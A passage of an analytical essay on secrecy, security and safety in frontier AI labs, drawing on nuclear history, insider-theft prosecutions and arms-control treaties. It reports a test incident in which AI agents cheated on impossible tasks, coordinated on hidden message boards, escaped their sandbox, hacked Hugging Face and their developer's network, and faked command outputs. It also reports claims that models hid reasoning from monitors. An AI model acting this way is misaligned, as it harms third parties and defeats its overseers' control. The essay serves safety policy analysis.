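Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the list of routes is incomplete, and an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. The levels are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for showing that a laboratory is secure. A laboratory without most of the level 4 measures probably can't keep out a leading intelligence agency, and even all of them might not be enough.

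AI may also make the five classes out of date. The framework classifies attackers by how many skilled people they employ and how much money they spend, but a criminal group with a good hacking model could do work that once required a much larger team. A developer that reached level 3 in 2025 might then need stronger defences to stop the same group with the same budget.

### The Google and OpenAI cases

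The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how an insider can get at an AI company's secrets. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. During that period Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and he later founded his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

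In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The American government has also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

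Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors had access to much of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway, but if the lawyers were right, dividing the material into compartments would have reduced what he could take. They also said there was no evidence that anyone had made commercial use of the files, so the case doesn't show how much a rival gains from such a theft. The case suggests that the law is a weak deterrent, because the recommended sentence was no more than six months, and even the longer one that Chhabria chose is light given how much a frontier laboratory's secrets could be worth.

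The OpenAI case is still an allegation. On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of intercepting or trying to intercept private conversations. Investigators say he hid a recording device in an executive conference room where he wasn't authorized to attend meetings. The complaint doesn't accuse him of spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

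In November prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI made throughout September. They said many of these involved "what may be trade secrets", and that he had been in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that when the case began, the authorities had not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government. A judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond in late November. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors planned to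 ask a judge on 3 December to return him to custody.

OpenAI said it had no sign that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. That is reassuring about the weights, but it doesn't cover what people said in the room. The Justice Department says meetings there often dealt with unpublished research, technical progress and work with governments. If the allegations are true, he could have learned about OpenAI's designs and capabilities without opening a protected file.

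OpenAI's staff found the device about two days after he allegedly installed it. But if the prosecutors are right about the recordings from throughout September, other recording went unnoticed for weeks. Ding's copying also went on for almost a year. These are only the cases that came to light, so they can't show how common such thefts are or how well a class 5 operation would do. But they support the experts' view that employees are at least as serious a risk as hackers.

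### What developers say about their own security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers have probably already put the measures of levels 1 and 2 in place, but they did not audit any company. Anthropic's highly restricted computing clusters sound like a step towards level 4, but the company's description doesn't give outsiders enough information to tell which class of attacker they would stop. Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This is equally hard to interpret, because it shows both that the company was looking hard and that it had many issues to find.

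A developer has a legitimate reason to keep the details of its defences private, since an attacker could use them. An independent inspector could examine the defences in confidence and publish only the security level they reach. That would give governments and rivals better evidence than the company's word, although the rating would be at least as uncertain as the levels themselves.

### When the researcher is an AI

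If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know the results, which makes leaks less likely. Human researchers can reveal results at conferences, sell them to pay off debts or take them to a rival, whereas a laboratory can run an AI system on isolated computers and record everything it does. Insights would also be easier to keep in one place, because most would be stored in the system's weights and research logs instead of on hundreds of laptops.

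But an AI that does research has the same access that makes human insiders dangerous. If it can read a company's whole codebase, it might answer someone's question with information that person isn't allowed to see. Security staff at frontier companies told RAND they were increasingly worried about this and about attackers tampering with a model's training data. The framework therefore restricts the use of secret insights as training data from level 2 upward, and at level 4 it bans coding assistants that run outside the laboratory's own computers.

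A misaligned system might take secrets out on its own initiative. RAND's researchers looked for this possibility in the experts' discussions, but their final list of 44 routes has no separate entry for it. The list treats AI mainly as a tool that leaks or that an outsider has corrupted. The missing entry now looks like a gap, since AI agents have already left developers' test environments.

Many of the usual precautions against insiders don't work on an AI system. It has no criminal record to check, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. Requiring two approvals gives little protection if both come from copies of the same model, because the copies may share a fault or a secret loyalty. A human could give one of the approvals, but would have to understand the work and keep up with it, which becomes harder as the system does more of the research.

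Compartments are also harder to maintain. A laboratory could give each copy of an AI researcher only one part of the project, but much of the system's benefit may come from combining results from every part. If the laboratory trains the next model on everything the copies have learned, that model's weights may contain the insights from every compartment. A thief who copied that one file could get much of the design along with the model.

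AI-led research would therefore probably reduce the number of small leaks but make a single theft much more damaging. This strengthens the case for protecting weights at the highest level, and may make that protection more practical, because fewer people would have to live under the restrictions. But a laboratory that relies on its AIs to keep secrets must also solve at least part of the alignment problem.

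## Accidents and incidents where secrecy hid the danger

Even perfect secrecy doesn't protect a laboratory from its own system. In the earlier example with two risks, it left the holder's 0.10 chance of disaster unchanged. That example treated the holder's risk as known, but accident reports show how secrecy can raise this risk without the people in charge noticing. We can't tell from these reports how often this happens, because investigators rarely write reports on secret projects where nothing went wrong.

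### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The wartime plant at Oak Ridge enriched uranium for the bomb, and the Army wanted to confine all the bomb designers' knowledge to Los Alamos. Senior staff at Oak Ridge therefore knew they were enriching uranium but not how the bomb worked, and most workers knew neither. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, describes what followed in *Los Alamos From Below*.

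Los Alamos kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how enriched the uranium was, but Oak Ridge kept getting the measurement wrong. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist, insisted on going there to find out why. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it would explode, a possibility they had not considered.

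The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and knew that the plant would never hold that much. But it didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium. A much smaller amount in solution could therefore start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby with radiation. In Feynman's telling, the Army first responded that it should never have let any information reach the workers, because "Now they are all upset."

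Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much material the plant could safely keep together, and sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman found more hazards than Segrè had, including boxes of uranium stacked in one room with more boxes just behind the wall. A colonel wanted him to tell the staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the physics was explained to the staff. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

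Feynman was probably right, because a worker who knows only how many boxes a room may hold has no reason to think about the room next door.

Feynman told this story years later, in a talk full of jokes at the Army's expense. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* confirms the main points, including that the plant stored enriched uranium solution in unsafe arrangements of drums holding 300 to 3,000 gallons. It draws on a local newspaper article and a biography of Feynman, so it isn't a fully independent check. Feynman's claim that the plant would have blown up is probably too strong, because such accidents usually kill by radiation without destroying the building.

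At Oak Ridge, the Army had hidden part of the design rather than a known defect, and without that part nobody at the plant could recognise the defect. The people who understood the physics were at Los Alamos and didn't see the tanks at Oak Ridge. An AI laboratory could recreate this split by keeping its safety staff out of the compartment where it trains its models.

Oak Ridge later became a centre for research on preventing such accidents. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* describes an accident there, reported in 1968, in which a spilled uranium solution started a chain reaction. Nobody received a measurable dose of radiation, because the experimenters had thick shielding and an alarm and left promptly. Understanding doesn't prevent every accident, though: Louis Slotin, a Los Alamos expert who had taught the head of the Oak Ridge programme,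 died after a tool slipped during an experiment in 1946.

### The control rods at Chernobyl

The Soviet nuclear industry knew about a serious defect in the Chernobyl reactor before it exploded on 26 April 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), a review by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes what happened to that knowledge.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type cooled by boiling water. Its operators controlled the chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency all the rods dropped into the core to shut it down. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators raised a rod all the way, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing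 part arrived. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown therefore began by increasing the power.

Staff at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania, discovered the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design, but he didn't. The plants never adopted the limits he recommended on raising rods. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

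Chernobyl's operators produced almost exactly those conditions during a test, with nearly all the rods raised. They knew they were supposed to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but they thought this was for balancing the power and didn't know how much the reactor's safety depended on it. The emergency shutdown that followed probably played a decisive part in destroying the reactor, although the IAEA's advisers say nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. An accident at an RBMK in Leningrad in 1975 had already exposed related weaknesses, but the organisations running the plants shared so little information that Chernobyl's staff didn't know what had caused that accident.

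Neglect mattered at least as much as secrecy before the accident, since the design engineer circulated the warning and nobody followed it up. Even a better-informed crew might have destroyed the reactor in some other way, because the operators improvised when the test didn't go as planned and the reactor had other flaws that could have led to much the same result.

The secrecy is clearer after the accident. Soviet scientists presented their account at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they argued that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned the design's weaknesses into a disaster. They didn't reveal the problem with the rods, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted their explanation. But the Soviet scientists did release data on the state of the core. Western analysts who tried to reproduce the surge found that the official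 causes didn't fully explain it, and they proposed the rod effect as a further cause. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

The analysts knew the reactor had exploded, which gave them an advantage over anyone reviewing the design before 1986. Still, people outside the Soviet Union found the defect within about a year using partial data, and the IAEA's advisers thought an independent review would surely have exposed the design's deficiencies before the accident.

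Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison, disagreed that the operators had mainly needed better explanations. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that if a reactor can explode in conditions its operators can't avoid, the only answer is to forbid its operation. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design. He was right that repairing a reactor is better than warning people about it, but until someone repaired this one, a warning was the only protection its operators could have had.

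### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a computer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by giving them 898 tasks in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack.

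The agents were trying to cheat. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among them. Most agents soon had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to learn how the scoring worked, but gained nothing by it.

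OpenAI's technical report shows that the agents' behaviour had been developing since May:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving messages for each other on an internal system | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet despite the restrictions | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw messages and forbidden internet access |
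| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the internal system | An alert led staff to the test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the system until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
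| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research network | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its role on 21 July |

The leaders who dealt with the failure in early July didn't know about the message board, although a team had seen agents using one in late May. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. It hasn't said why the information didn't reach the leaders, so the cause may have been ordinary disorganisation. The result was similar to that of the Ignalina discovery, because people who could have stopped the tests lacked information their colleagues had. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

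Hugging Face had no warning of the July attack. Agents had used exposed credentials for its user accounts twice in May. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, but Hugging Face would have wanted to know. Hugging Face's own staff caught the intruders. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. The agents had also taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud company.

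In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. The government therefore went more than two months without a warning, including at least ten days when OpenAI knew about the access.

OpenAI also used fewer safeguards on this unreleased model than on its products. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do without them. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the original tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors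 after it knew what to look for.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. According to Greenblatt's summary, around 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

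Those dates seriously limited the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only that week. The agreement excluded the message boards of May and June, the later attacks on OpenAI's own network, the safeguards and the company's response. The investigators could therefore check how the agents behaved during the week of the attack, but not how OpenAI had missed the earlier warnings. For that, the public depends on OpenAI's own account, which is fairly candid. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report the missed warnings because OpenAI had published them.

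The investigators stated that, except where noted in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Redaction was therefore a smaller problem here than in METR's later work at Anthropic. A company can also hide a defect by choosing which questions an investigator may ask, and doing so does nothing to protect its design.

Agents had deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts, so some of the records were unreliable. The fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot, and the investigators found few signs that agents wanted to deceive people. A more capable system might conceal its fakes better, and a company that reviewed its own records in private could then sincerely report that it had found nothing wrong.

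METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This access would bring them much closer to the design than the July investigation did, so companies would have a better reason to want confidentiality.

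### The argument over internal-only models

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that their newest models can be released at all, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November that cites more than two dozen sources. The sources said the models were difficult and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

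All the sources are anonymous. The article doesn't name the models, give test results, or say how many sources had seen the tests themselves. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the sources risked their jobs by talking, and OpenAI's published account confirms that at least one unreleased model got past the company's controls. The article is good evidence that many insiders are alarmed, but it can't establish that the newest models are uncontrollable.

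Keeping a dangerous model internal prevents criminals from renting it and competitors from distilling it, and lets the company watch everything it does. But an internal model works inside the research network, where a misaligned system could do the most damage to its developer, and it may help build the next model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

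An internal model also gets no testing from customers, although a developer can still give a few outside testers access to it.

The companies haven't kept these models' capabilities secret. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician, helped by an unreleased Claude model, has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Competitors learn from such an announcement what is possible, while most outsiders still can't examine the model for defects.

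Openness about defects may also hurt companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time on the morning the Axios article appeared. The article may not have caused the fall, but executives who believe it did will be less eager to publish bad test results. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

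### How secrecy fails as the only safeguard

When a developer relies on secrecy alone, four things can go wrong:

- An unaligned system is as dangerous to its holder as to anyone else.
- Faults go unreviewed.
- Outsiders get no warning.
- One leak ends all the protection.

OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network before and after they attacked Hugging Face, and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. Secrecy towards competitors would not have helped, because the agents were already inside. They had narrow goals, and OpenAI could still shut them down. A developer might not be able to shut down a superintelligence with goals of its own.

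The clearest failure the two nuclear cases share is lack of review. Each organisation had people who could have recognised the danger, but they weren't in the control room or on the factory floor. If nobody fully understands an AI-built system, outside reviewers would also be less likely to find a fault, though they might still notice odd behaviour that the developer had come to accept.

When an accident is kept secret, people nearby can't protect themselves and other developers go on to make the same mistake. In Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials left residents unprotected by blaming contaminated meat for the anthrax deaths. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A laboratory that gives its agents impossible tasks and a shared system to write to could see the same behaviour, and would have had no reason to look for it if OpenAI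 had not reported it.

A leak can do more harm when secrecy is the only protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous hacking model has a 20% chance of leaking within a year. Without other protection, the chance that an outsider can use it to cause serious harm is also 20%. If defenders have repaired enough software that a thief would succeed only one time in ten, the chance falls to 2%. The July attack shows how fast a leak can spread among AI systems. After one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. OpenAI says it has since redesigned its research network so that breaking one control should not be enough to reach the internet.

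### Reporting a defect without revealing the design

Publishing a defect can also help attackers. Criminals can use a description of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software to break in, and a description of how to make a model ignore its restrictions works for anyone who can use the model. Reports on how companies monitor their models might end up in the training data of later models, which could learn what the monitors look for.

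The standard practice for software flaws is to tell the people who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else. OpenAI followed it in July, when it reported the flaws that its agents had found to the company that made the software. Its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), didn't name the product, but an update a week later did. This practice works less well for a fault in a model's alignment, because there may be no repair to wait for. A developer can still warn others about what to watch for without giving the steps that produce the behaviour.

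Aviation has a system for sharing warnings that people might otherwise keep to themselves. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident there. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and people who promptly report an honest mistake get some protection from punishment.

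These reports rarely need to contain a manufacturer's secrets. A pilot can explain that a warning light is easy to misread without knowing how the aircraft's engines work. RBMK operators could have learned that raising too many control rods made an emergency shutdown dangerous, and a foreign government would have learned almost nothing from that warning about how to build the reactor. An AI developer could similarly report what its system did, in what circumstances, which safeguards missed it and whether a remedy worked, while leaving out the weights, the training recipe and the details of any attack.

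OpenAI's August account comes close to this. It identifies four patterns behind the attack: cheating for rewards, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. A competitor could test its own models for all four without learning how to build OpenAI's.

Warning others without revealing the design is harder when the defect comes from the training method. OpenAI thinks its agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained models to work in teams. Disclosing this helps other developers avoid the problem, but it also reveals something about how OpenAI trains its models. If a useful warning requires a more specific detail, such as which kind of training task caused the fault, a developer might give that detail only to a confidential body that could warn others in general terms.

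Such a body would have problems that NASA doesn't. An anonymous report from one of thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a competitor could often guess which one had the accident. Airlines also compete less than AI companies do on what makes them safe. Another problem is that early reports are often wrong. For example, OpenAI first described the main model in the July attack as a "pre-release model" and said a week later that it had never intended to release it. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such changes as long as the company dates them and doesn't silently alter the old text. Requiring a complete explanation before the first warning would leave other people exposed while the company investigated.

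Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued after the attack that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. His company's business depends on openly shared models, though its staff did use open-source models to investigate the break-in. But publishing the weights of the model that attacked Hugging Face would have given attackers the same ability. The incident therefore supports openness about defects much more strongly than openness about designs.

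A report also achieves little unless it reaches someone who can stop the system. The Ignalina warning reached the other plants, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff knew that the agents were misusing an internal system. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But only OpenAI's own staff apply that rule, and the company can change it. Independent evaluators placed inside the company could check whether it follows the rule.

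## What treaties, export controls and inspections add to secrecy

An evaluator inside OpenAI could tell Americans whether the company follows its own safety rules, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe an American evaluator. Rival countries need a way to check each other's promises without trusting the other side's staff. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets inspectors check a great deal without learning how to build a bomb, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no provision for routine inspections.

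### How the nuclear bargain works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

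Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which audits the declarations. Each plant reports how much uranium and plutonium arrives, leaves and stays. Inspectors weigh and sample the material and seal containers, and cameras record what happens between visits. The agency aims to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing, which it takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

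Treaties, export controls and inspections don't require anyone to reveal a bomb design. Countries without nuclear weapons shouldn't have one, and the five nuclear powers don't have to let inspectors into their weapons laboratories. Centrifuge plants were harder to inspect because their owners feared that inspectors would learn how the machines worked. In the early 1980s, the countries concerned agreed to short-notice visits to the halls where the centrifuges run. Inspectors can see whether someone has rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium, but they can't take a centrifuge apart.

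The accounts of nuclear material cover only what a country declares. In the 1980s Iraq ran part of a secret nuclear weapons programme at a site that inspectors regularly visited, in buildings they had no right to enter. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors go to undeclared places and take samples of dust and soil. The agreement is voluntary, and some countries haven't accepted it.

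Exporting countries add their own controls. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for nuclear sales. The Khan network later got around these conditions.

The bargain also had to suit the strongest countries. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from gaining the same ability.

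### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

Inspectors of biological laboratories have no material they can count the way nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium. A few microbes can grow into a large stock within days, so a country could destroy its supply before a visit and replace it afterwards. The Biological Weapons Convention also allows work on dangerous microbes for protective purposes. Anthrax found in a laboratory may therefore be meant for a weapon or a vaccine, and the difference can lie mostly in what the scientists intend to do with it.

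From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of declarations and inspection visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose American defensive research and drug companies' trade secrets. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can still complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

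The American objection was probably right about routine visits, but it held inspections to too high a standard. At Sverdlovsk, inspectors could have cast serious doubt on the official story just by mapping where the victims had been, even if they found no weapon.

The table compares these cases with AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None as tight, though companies can screen DNA orders | Advanced chips |
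| Visibility | High for large plants, lower for small centrifuge plants | Low | High for large data centres, low for what they compute |
| Civilian use | Electricity and medicine | Medicine and farming | Most kinds of office work and research |
| Holders | Nine countries | Unknown | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, plus anyone who downloads open weights |
| What secrecy protects | Warhead and centrifuge designs | Strains, production methods and trade secrets | Weights and algorithmic insights |
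| What outsiders inspect | Declared material in countries without weapons | Nothing under the treaty | Whatever a company allows |

Chips are a chokepoint for AI, much as bomb-grade uranium is for nuclear weapons, but inspectors would face a problem closer to the one in biology, where the same equipment has both harmless and dangerous uses. An inspector learns a lot from finding bomb-grade uranium, but a data center looks the same whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model.

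### When inspection reveals too much

Two rivals that each cut their forces by half could end up about as safe as before for less money, yet such agreements are rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other isn't cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. If the least inspection that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even if both want one.

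Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War and in Iraq after 1991. UN inspectors there wanted access to the security services that were hiding records of the weapons programmes. Those services also protected Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. Saddam therefore had good reason to think that full cooperation would make him easier to kill.

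In an example with invented figures, one country will sign an AI treaty only if inspectors have at least an 80% chance of catching a forbidden training run. Its rival will accept no more than a 5% chance that the inspections leak its design. Letting inspectors read all the code gives a 90% chance of catching the run but a 30% chance of a leak. Counting chips from outside lowers the chance of a leak to 1%, but also lowers the chance of catching the run to 40%. Neither method meets both conditions, so the countries can't make a deal. If engineers invent a method with an 80% chance of catching the run and a 3% chance of a leak, the two countries can sign without trusting each other any more than before.

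Design secrecy therefore stops rivals from believing a developer's promises, a drawback that the race models leave out. A government that says it has stopped training more powerful systems can prove this only by showing what its data centres are doing, which may mean revealing the code it wants to hide. Inspection is also riskier for AI than for many weapons, because an inspector can carry away a training method just by understanding it, which isn't true of a missile. The leader has more to lose from this than the follower, so it is likely to resist inspection more.

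### An offer from the country that is ahead

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled the world's uranium and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would have surrendered its weapons only after the authority was running, but the Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed before it accepted the controls.

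Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The fear was reasonable, because the plan would have ended independent Soviet research while letting the Americans keep their bombs for a time and their knowledge forever. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame several other causes, including American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Hatz notes that they still regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive.

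A country that led in AI and proposed that everyone stop would face the same suspicion, even if it were sincere. Secrecy would make the suspicion worse, because rivals couldn't tell how far ahead the leader was or whether it had stopped too. The offer would look fairer if the leading countries were nearly level, but a leader that thinks it is far ahead sees little reason to make one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump saying in September 2026, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, whereas most tests of released models suggest four to eight months.

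### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a very different proposal, which assumes that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence alone. It compares the situation to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares attack because the other would retaliate, and calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tries to gain a monopoly on advanced AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, because the rivals would be in danger whether that country kept control of the system or lost it.

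The rivals would start with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply through its computers, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer couldn't prevent all this. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and spies could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these threats explicit, keep large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them.

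They treat terrorists and other rogue actors separately, because threats may not deter them. For these actors they recommend nonproliferation, meaning that governments should track chips, protect model weights and require safeguards on the models companies offer. They also suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues would keep secrets from terrorists but not try very hard to keep them from superpowers. They consider it implausible that a company could keep out the strongest intelligence agencies without crippling itself, partly because it would lose its many Chinese researchers. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted a laboratory secure enough to keep China out.

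"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would be tempted to attack each other's AI projects, and that the result could be stable. The first claim is more convincing than the second. Nuclear deterrence works partly because retaliation would be devastating and almost certain. A cyberattack might stop one data centre for a few weeks, but large developers have several. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Bombing a data centre after training has finished may achieve nothing, because the developer can keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere.

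A rival would also have trouble judging when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI systems improve gradually, and even their developers may not know which training run will produce a decisive system. A government may therefore wait too long for certainty, or act early and start a war over an ordinary product. Better algorithms would make the problem harder by letting developers use smaller data centres that are easier to hide.

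### Whether a hidden project invites attack

As an invented example, suppose a government would lose 100 units if its rival gained a monopoly on superintelligence, and 20 units if it prevented this with a successful attack. It has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of a monopoly is above 20%. If inspectors report that the rival's project has only a 2% chance of leading to one, the government does not attack. If it knows only that a heavily guarded site is using as much electricity as a city, it might guess 30% and attack.

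The historical record is mixed. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret. But in 1981 it had also bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had been declared to the IAEA, and Iraq responded by moving to a larger, secret programme. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed, after Iraq had failed for years to prove it had got rid of them. South Africa built its bombs in secret, and nobody attacked it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did.

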